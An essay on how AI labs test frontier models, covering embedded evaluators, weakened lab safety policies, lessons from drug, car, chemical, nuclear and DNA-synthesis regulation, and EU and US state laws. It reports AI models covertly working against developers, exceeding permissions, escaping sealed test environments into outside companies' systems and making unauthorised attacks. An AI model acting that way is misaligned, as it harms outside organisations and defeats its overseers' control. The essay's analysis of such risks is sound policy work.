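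Voluntary testing has been weakest on independent publication. Stelling and colleagues checked whether labs had committed to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all 12 labs scored zero. Government testing doesn't fix this, because CAISI's work under the May agreements takes place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Secrecy is sensible for a test that shows how to attack a power grid, but it means the public has to trust the government as well as the lab.

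### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since taken some action on these pledges, and Anthropic has done more than OpenAI.

Anthropic started with the consulting firm Accenture, an odd choice for an independent evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has an incentive to avoid upsetting a business partner.

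On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to get employee-like access. Six people received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers. In the lowest, an organisation such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks, but METR has less power than they do. It can only write about what it finds, whereas a bank examiner works for an agency that can punish the bank. Anthropic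 could also end the arrangement.

OpenAI's version came a month later, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is checking whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than auditing.

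Comparing METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI shows how much "embedded" can vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside a few categories | If staff who lack prior approval get in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
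| Using what staff say | Free to publish, subject to the agreed redactions | OpenAI must confirm it formally, or Apollo must establish it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining the limits | May say whether redactions were justified | May say what it could not check and when OpenAI refused to confirm something |

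Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of an assessment an essential part of the pilot. This right is valuable because readers can discount a report that states its gaps. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four could talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

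Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because evaluators who need permission to talk to most staff do not have employee-like access.

The restrictions are more worrying because OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if other employees believe the two men, they will probably say less to an assessor, even if the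 contract allows them to say more.

It is too early to judge what the evaluators will achieve, since Apollo's four months run into 2027. The hardest moment will come when one of these teams wants to publish something that could delay a model's release.

### When a promise becomes expensive

Anthropic presented its first safety policy, in 2023, as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards fell behind, it would pause. By May 2025, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic would disclose that it had lowered them and urge the American government to regulate.

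In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other labs did not. Semafor reported at the time that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The two-lab game with one prize would predict this change. Anthropic had done more than any other lab to make voluntary pauses respectable, but it decided that pausing alone would put it at too great a disadvantage.

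Anthropic did at least explain its changes at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this with quieter changes at other labs. In the third version of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced a fairly precise warning sign, AI doubling the pace of AI research, with the vaguer "substantially accelerating". It also stopped naming the internal councils that would review the risks. xAI committed in its draft to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the final version it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications. Some of these changes may reflect lessons about what works, but outsiders can't tell without an explanation.

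Google DeepMind's revision also let the lab justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk compared with rivals' models. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Each clause is reasonable for one lab, since withholding a model does little good if customers can get the same thing elsewhere. Together, however, they allow the acceptable level of risk to rise over time. If each new release may be 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available, the acceptable risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though no single release raises it by more than 10%.

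Anthropic's own escape clause, with its promise to ask for regulation, comes close to admitting that labs need a common rule.

### When the result is bad

The best evidence for trusting labs is that they held back two models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which could find and exploit weaknesses in software fast enough to alarm national security officials. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) recounts that Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. No statute required this, and Anthropic had weakened its written promise two months earlier, so a lab can behave better than its policy requires.

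Anthropic probably gave up less through the restriction than it seems. It could still work with the selected organisations, and it gained a reputation for both power and caution. It also had little reason to fear that a rival would sell the same capability the next week.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to what Ball predicted about dangerous releases. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal.

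The circumstances were unusual, though. OpenAI was under Senate investigation over Hugging Face and was about to sign the White House accord, so releasing a model with that particular fault would have been very hard to defend. The company also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime. The tests were OpenAI's own, so outsiders can't tell how bad the result was or whether OpenAI had already sold an earlier model with a similar result.

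xAI did the opposite. Its draft framework set numerical limits for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits for hacking, according to Stelling and colleagues. The next month, xAI published the final framework without the limits. It had also released Grok 4 without a model card, where labs usually report test results, despite having committed to sharing such results. The draft was not binding policy, but this is still the clearest example of a lab changing its standard instead of its model.

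GPT-6 Astra is a more ambiguous case. The version that made unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations lacked the filters that OpenAI used at release. Releasing the model with them may have been reasonable, since a bad result can justify either better safeguards or a delay. But OpenAI alone judged whether the filters were good enough. Under its framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks."

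### Tests that reached outside systems

In 2026 some safety tests caused the kind of harm they were meant to measure, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had escaped test environments that should have been sealed and entered outside organisations' systems. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. No court has yet examined the claim.

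These incidents raise problems for both sides of the dispute. The labs were testing for dangerous abilities, as everyone says they should, but nobody outside had checked whether the tests were safe to run. However, a law that only required more tests would create more chances for an accident. It would need to cover how labs contain the model during a test as well as what they measure.

The labs' response gives some support to Ball's view that standards grow out of experience. Apollo argued that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. Within weeks, two labs had agreed to let evaluators examine training and internal use, which is faster than a legislature would have acted. But the labs learned this through harm to a company that had not agreed to take part, and that harm was small compared with what a more capable model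 might do.

### How voluntary the record is

Labs did most of this while governments were threatening to require it or had already begun to. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls labs' voluntary commitments the governance that actually operates for the most capable systems. That description was too simple by 2026, because European and Californian rules already referred to safety frameworks. A framework that a lab published in 2024 is therefore better evidence of voluntary behaviour than one from 2026.

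The government agreements also don't show what labs would have done if they had been sure that no mandate would come. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, while the White House was considering compulsory tests before release, which one of its senior officials compared to drug approval. The timing fits Ball and Frazier's earlier argument that fear of a mandate would encourage labs to volunteer.

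Observers disagree about whether OpenAI's use of embedded assessors is voluntary. Mowshowitz says nobody was forcing the company, while ITPro, citing the accord, says political pressure did. OpenAI faced no legal penalty for refusing, but refusing would have been embarrassing two months after Altman's pledge. That kind of pressure works on a famous lab during a scandal, but it is unlikely to have much effect on a company such as DeepSeek, which made no pledge and whose customers may not care what the US government thinks.

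Politics had the least influence on the labs' earliest voluntary steps, such as OpenAI's decision to let outsiders test GPT-4. These steps are encouraging, but OpenAI also had less to lose by testing then. Models were less capable, so a bad result was less likely, and fewer serious rivals were in a position to overtake it.

The record also contains no test of the kind Ball's prediction starts with, one that experts broadly endorse and that has a result that should stop a release. The nearest equivalent may be METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. OpenAI included it among the outside tests of GPT-5, which shows that a lab will accept a respected measurement, but there is no agreed limit at which a model fails. No lab has yet had to decide whether to hold back a model that failed a test most specialists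 accept while its rivals were about to release something comparable.

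## What happened in other industries

Companies in medicines, cars, chemicals, nuclear power and DNA synthesis have faced a choice like the one now facing AI labs. Specialists trusted a safety test or practice that, for a time, nobody had to use. In each industry, we can see which companies adopted it anyway, which held out, whether a law followed and what changed afterwards.

### Medicines

After failing to get the federal government to evaluate new medicines, the American Medical Association (AMA) set up its own Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905 to do so. According to Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the AMA's laboratory checked what a drug contained, while respected specialists judged its safety and looked for exaggerated claims. A drug that passed could carry the AMA's seal and be advertised in its journal. This is very close to what Ball has in mind for AI, since credible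 experts backed a specific test, no law required it, and passing it was good for business.

The scheme lasted about half a century and covered "a substantial part of the drug marketplace", according to FDA's *The History of Drug Regulation*. But it missed the worst part of that market, patent medicines, which often had secret recipes and made up 72% of drug sales by 1900. The journal's editor, Fishbein, explained in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that the Council dealt only with products sold to doctors. Patent medicine companies advertised to the public, so losing access to a medical journal did not hurt them.

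Some people in the medical trade resented the scheme too. *Look for the Union Label* (1907) called the Council's list a boycott of any manufacturer independent enough to refuse its terms. When the AMA asked other journals to reject advertisements for drugs the Council had not approved, *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) replied that the independent medical press should refuse. A company could therefore skip the test and still advertise to doctors.

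The patent medicine companies eventually started vetting their own advertising. Time reported that their trade association, aware that Congress might impose new rules, had reviewed $70 million worth of advertising copy in a year. But vetting advertisements is much easier than testing the medicines.

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company decided to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a very effective drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Massengill had not submitted the product to the American Medical Association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, and no law required it to test for safety.

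A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison after doctors reported deaths. Government inspectors then recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, but they could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", they would have had no legal power to act. The voluntary scheme failed because one company skipped the tests and its product was dangerous enough for that to cause deaths.

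According to the FDA, a bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. It passed in 1938, after the deaths. The new law required companies to give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, from "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", but did not specify the tests. Many people now want a similar law for AI, which would require safety evaluations and leave the details to specialists.

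It worked only moderately well. Officials used it to keep worthless cancer and diabetes remedies off the market, but companies' research stayed poor. By the late 1940s, leading researchers knew that a good drug trial should assign patients at random to a treatment or a control group and, where possible, keep both doctor and patient from knowing which was which. Yet Junod cites an expert's estimate that 45% of trials in 1951 had no control group. At Senate hearings that began in 1958, a leading pharmacologist testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". The FDA's chief counsel later recalled that companies would give a doctor some samples and get back a letter saying that eight patients had taken the drug and "got along fine".

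The best researchers agreed on controlled trials, yet many companies did not use them for more than a decade. This is evidence against the idea that labs will adopt a test once experts agree on it. Controlled trials cost far more than laboratory checks, which may partly explain the delay, but an AI test that could stop a release would be expensive too.

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, later harmed over 10,000 children worldwide, according to Vargesson (2015), *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. Most of them were outside the United States, where the FDA had not approved the drug for sale because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, doubted that it was safe. Tegmark greatly overstated the harm in his debate with Ball. According to Shapira's transcript, he said that the drug had caused "over a hundred thousand American babies" to be born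 without arms or legs.

Some Americans did take thalidomide, because the company that wanted to sell it had sent samples to thousands of doctors. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* reports that nearly 20,000 patients received the drug, including 624 who were pregnant. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the country. The writer Jennifer Vanderbes has found about 100 living survivors, so the official count was much too low, but her figure is still about a thousandth of Tegmark's.

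A review before sale kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies while companies sold it in dozens of other countries. The American victims were harmed mainly while the drug was still experimental, a stage the review didn't cover. The company could hand it out without the FDA's approval, and doctors didn't have to tell patients what it was. An AI law that covered only public releases would leave a similar gap.

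Thalidomide also shows how a test can miss the danger it is meant to find. Researchers usually screened drugs on mice, and Vargesson explains that mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys. Regulators now want results from several species.

In 1962 Congress ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline. It also required patients' consent to experimental drugs and proof from "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug worked. Congress left specialists to define the key words, and the FDA published its definition only in 1970. The agency then tried to withdraw older drugs that seemed not to work. By the end of 1971 it had turned down dozens of manufacturers' requests for a hearing, none of them backed by enough evidence to justify one. These drugs were worse than average, since the FDA already suspected them, but companies had been selling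 them for years.

Ball's complaint that drug trials measure the average patient is largely about this standard, so the reform had a drawback. It also took 32 years to turn a vague duty to test into a clear definition of a good test. People who want experts to fill in the details of an AI law later should probably give them a deadline.

The AMA had dropped its seal by the mid-1950s. Junod notes that this led to a surge in advertising in its journals. The AMA may have felt that the FDA now did much of the same work, but it also stood to make money by rejecting fewer drugs.

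### Cars

Seat belts raise the same question of whether companies will adopt something that plainly works, although a belt is a safeguard rather than a test. Ford gained nothing by offering belts in 1956. Any car maker could copy the three-point belt Volvo introduced in 1959. Bommasani and colleagues describe nearly a decade of fact-finding and debate, with the industry opposed, before the federal government required belts in all new cars in 1968.

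Even after cars had to have seat belts, most people didn't wear them. In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven did, and in a 1984 poll 65% of Americans opposed mandatory seat belt laws. States began requiring drivers to wear belts around that time, and the public came to support the laws. Bommasani and colleagues cite a federal estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. The first mandate achieved little of that by itself, because it required cars to have belts but didn't require people to wear them. A law that required labs to run a test but let them ignore the result could have the same problem.

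Crash ratings are a much more favorable example for people who oppose mandates. Starting with 1979 models, the federal government crashed cars into a wall at 35 miles per hour and published the results. The law required cars to protect people only at 30 miles per hour, and a crash at 35 involves about 36% more energy. Manufacturers didn't have to do well at the higher speed, but a bad rating was embarrassing, and they redesigned their cars to avoid one.

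Insurers later did the same thing with no government involvement. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Only three of the first 11 models it tested did acceptably or better. Over the next few years manufacturers strengthened their cars, and good results became common. Companies changed their products to pass a tough new test from a credible body, which is more or less what Ball predicts for AI.

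But the Institute buys its cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't refuse the test, shorten it or suppress the result. Car buyers also care about the result because they would be the ones in the crash. And the ratings supplemented a legal minimum, which kept the worst cars off the road whether or not buyers read the ratings.

Manufacturers also learned to pass the exact test. In 2016 the Institute crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side. All seven protected the driver well, but only one protected the passenger equally well. The Institute then began rating the passenger's side too, and manufacturers improved it. An AI tester would need the same freedom to change the test once labs had learned to pass it.

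### Chemicals

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and public trust in the chemical industry collapsed. The industry's main American trade association responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and preparing for emergencies, and required every member company to sign up. But for its first decade or so, the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

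In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cleaned up faster than companies outside it. They followed more than 3,000 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases of toxic chemicals by how poisonous the chemicals were, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business.

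Members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. They had also tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business to begin with, which suggests that some joined because they needed the good publicity. The whole industry was getting cleaner, so the members' records alone would have made the programme look like a success.

The study can't prove that joining made companies worse, because members and outsiders may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. But it strongly suggests that a promise with no inspections or penalties failed. The White House accord on AI does call for outside auditors, but it has no penalties either.

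In later research, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, but they estimated that it cut accidents at members' plants by more than half. A plausible explanation is that a company loses its own plant and workers in an explosion, while its neighbours breathe the pollution. Market demand for AI testing is likewise weaker when the harm falls on strangers.

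King and Lenox could do this research only because a 1986 law required large plants to report their toxic releases every year. Without that law, nobody could have checked the industry's claims, which is another reason to require AI labs to report.

### Nuclear power

The most successful voluntary scheme began after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

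INPO sends a team of experienced operators into each plant about every two years. They watch the staff work for a couple of weeks, compare what they see with the industry's best practice, and grade the plant. INPO keeps the reports confidential, but the chief executives of all the companies meet and learn how each plant did, so an executive with a bad grade has to face peers whose businesses his plant is putting at risk.

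Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*, after a common saying in the industry. Operators believed that the public would not forgive another accident and that the government might respond by closing everyone's plants. They also shared the financial risk, because federal law required every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant did more damage than its insurance covered. The industry's own insurer required INPO membership and later considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

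Peer pressure sometimes failed in the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own safety body, spent years warning the Philadelphia Electric Company about its Peach Bottom plant, and the company did little. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives left. INPO knew more about the plant than the regulator did, but the company took INPO seriously only after the regulator ordered the shutdown.

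American nuclear plants became much more reliable over this period. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and by 2002 about 90%. Plants that rarely break down tend to be safer, but reliability isn't the same as safety. The regulator was also tightening its rules in those years, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

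At the time, most nuclear operators were local monopolies. They sold electricity in different areas at prices that state officials set, and could usually pass the cost of safety on to customers. A company lost nothing by teaching its neighbour how to run a safer reactor. AI labs may depend on each other's safety too, since a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all of them, but a lab can also profit from a rival's caution, which a power company could not.

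### DNA synthesis

The DNA synthesis industry makes genetic material to order, and most of the market began checking for dangerous orders before any disaster had happened. In 2009, several of the largest companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check that the customer is legitimate. By its own estimate, the consortium's members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, which is impressive uptake for a test that costs money and brings in no customers.

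Having 80% of DNA companies screen their orders is much less useful than having seat belts in 80% of cars. The belts better protect most people in crashes, but a terrorist can still buy DNA from a company that doesn't screen. That company also saves money and can undercut those that do. The same goes for AI models that could help someone make a weapon.

Companies that screen their orders can also miss dangerous ones. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus that the researchers had disguised with fairly simple tricks. Some of those companies screened their orders, so part of the problem was the quality of the screening, which wider adoption would not have fixed.

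However, voluntary screening has sometimes improved quickly. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software no longer recognised many of them. The team had privately warned the software's developers, and several released improvements before the findings became public, a pace that a regulator would have struggled to match.

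The United States has relied on guidance and on conditions attached to federal funding. Federal guidance on screening dates from 2010 and is voluntary. A framework issued in 2024 would have required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Even a working version would not cover buyers without federal grants. A Senate bill from early 2026, sponsored by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require the companies themselves to screen.

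The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would also require screening by law. Many of the companies that already screen have welcomed such rules, which would impose the same costs on their cheaper competitors.

Ball has said the state should step in on DNA screening to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic. Yet in that industry, specialists endorsed a test and most companies ran it, which is close to what he predicts for AI labs, and this still wasn't enough.

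### When nearly every company took part

These histories are a biased sample, because people write books about an industry's safety rules mostly when something has gone wrong. We hear much less about industries that relied on voluntary testing and had no disaster. Electrical goods may be one example. Since the 1890s, American manufacturers have sent their products to Underwriters Laboratories, a private tester that insurers helped to start, although shops and local building codes often require this testing.

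The bias can also make laws look more effective than they are. Legislators tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. The salmonella outbreak before Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grades made it similarly hard to tell how much the grades helped.

These cases don't show that voluntary testing fails four times out of five. It is more useful to look at what the industries with high uptake had in common. Nuclear operators all joined INPO. Car manufacturers couldn't avoid crash ratings, and most responded to them. DNA companies came fairly close to full uptake. Responsible Care also signed up every member of its trade association, but I would not count that as success because signing required so little of a company.

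| What helped | Where it helped | Does it hold for AI labs? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers don't need the company's permission | Crash ratings | Partly. Anyone can test a public model, but labs control access to unreleased ones |
| Everyone can compare the results | Crash ratings; INPO's grades, among chief executives | Not yet. Labs use different tests, and no agreed score means that a model fails |
| Customers are the people at risk | Crash ratings | Partly. It holds for errors that hurt users, but not for attacks on strangers |
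| One company's accident hurts all the others | Nuclear power | Partly. A disaster would probably bring restrictions on every lab, but no law makes labs pay for each other's accidents |
| Companies don't lose business by being careful | Nuclear power | No. Labs compete for the same customers |
| A regulator or insurer can punish a company that ignores the result | Nuclear power | Weakly. The White House accord has no penalties, and insurers cover very little of the risk |
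| There are few companies, and new ones find it hard to enter | Nuclear power; DNA synthesis, to a lesser extent | Mostly, for the leading American labs. Foreign labs and open-weight models make it less true |

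## What the laws now in force require and what they have achieved

A nuclear operator that had ignored its industry's own inspectors for years took them seriously once a regulator shut its plant. Four laws give governments some power over AI labs, though mostly much weaker than the power to shut a plant. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 begin in 2028.

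None of the laws now in force names a test that a model has to pass. The American laws mostly require a lab to write its own safety framework, publish it and follow it. The European law requires evaluations, but relies on experts to work out how to do them and lets the lab propose how much risk is acceptable.

### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

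European law requires safety evaluations to reflect the state of the art, so the duty can change without another vote. Europe didn't wait for experts to agree before passing the law, but how much it demands depends on how far they agree. If specialists settle on a better test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, a lab that keeps using the old one may be breaking the law. Where specialists disagree, a lab can choose the method that suits it and defend it as state of the art.

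In 2025, independent experts drafted a code of practice that fills in some of the detail. Labs that sign it can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. They promise to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, and generally bring in outside evaluators. A lab can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Each lab sets its own limits on acceptable risk but has to justify them.

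*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey Article 55 of the AI Act, so only the method of proving compliance is voluntary.

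Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The power to test is probably the most valuable, because a lab that refuses access risks a fine.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. He then asked a group of experts for advice.

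The 2025 California report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommended more disclosure, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, an approach it called "trust but verify". *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes how Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, rebuilt his new bill, SB 53, around these recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025, about three months after the final report. Experts can evidently move a legislature quickly when they agree, though in this case they had agreed on disclosure rather than on a safety test.

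California's law relies more on trusting AI developers than on verifying their claims. An earlier draft required yearly audits from 2030, but the final text does not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

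### New York and Illinois

New York also started with a tougher bill. The legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amended act drops that ban and caps fines at $3 million, but it gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident.

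Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the earlier laws by requiring independent verification. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this requirement the significant addition. From January 2028, a large lab must hire an outside auditor every year. The lab and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

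| Law | Main duty | Start date | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluate models by state-of-the-art methods and reduce systemic risks | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | The AI Office, which can test models itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report test summaries and incidents | January 2026 | The attorney general; no audit | $1 million per violation |
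| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports | January 2027 | A new office in the financial regulator; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Registration from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | An auditor the lab hires; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

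Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, the auditor reports whether the lab "substantially complied" with its duties and assesses its internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the lab's framework is strict enough. Under the FRONTIER Act in Congress, verifiers would judge whether the framework is strict enough.

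The definition of an incident is narrow too. The Illinois text lists four kinds, three of which involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth could apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have disputed that its model did this, or that it materially increased the risk. California uses nearly the same definition, so a lab might not have to report a similar break-in there either.

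Illinois does better on unreleased models. Large labs must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

### Keeping your own promises

Suppose one lab promises in its framework to spend 200 hours trying to break each model's safeguards, and another promises "appropriate" testing. The first lab spends 150 hours and the second spends 20. An Illinois auditor would have to report the first lab's shortfall, and the state could fine that lab. The second lab could pass, although it tested far less. The first lab would then have a good reason to remove the number from its framework.

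This is the serious version of the common complaint that audits without standards create liability but not safety, and the complaint is partly right. But a compliance audit can still catch a lab that falsely claims to have run a test, and careless companies often fail at simple things like this. Illinois also requires the framework to describe how the lab incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If experts agreed that 200 hours was the minimum, the second lab would find its vagueness harder to defend.

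In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards weren't required for this model. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not been fined. If the law had specified the safeguards, the two sides would have argued about what OpenAI did rather than how to interpret its framework.

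### What labs have changed

The clearest effect so far is on what labs publish. Stelling and colleagues found that only 12 of the 20 companies that promised a safety framework at Seoul had produced one, and that some labs had quietly rewritten theirs. SB 53 now requires the large labs it covers to publish a framework and to explain any material change to it within 30 days.

OpenAI went further than it had to. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, it released a Frontier Governance Framework, which according to Mondaq it designed to match the laws of all three states. Two of those laws had not yet taken effect. OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, calling it one of the strongest frontier safety laws in the country.

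It is much harder to find a model that any of these laws delayed, or a test that a lab added because of them. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if rivals did not, and the law did not prevent this. Labs did let in more outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, after European regulators asked about outside evaluation. But the labs were also responding to the summer's break-ins and to pressure from the White House, so European law may have contributed little.

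The size of the fines may explain some of this. For a lab with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $3 million in New York or Illinois, about 40 minutes' revenue, and $1.2 billion in Europe. A lab might reasonably treat the American fine as a cost of doing business, though it would probably worry more about being caught lying than about the fine.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes binding requests for information, sent on 29 August, about model security, independent evaluations and how labs monitor their models after release. Labs can be fined for misleading answers, and if the answers aren't enough, the office can run its own evaluation of the model.

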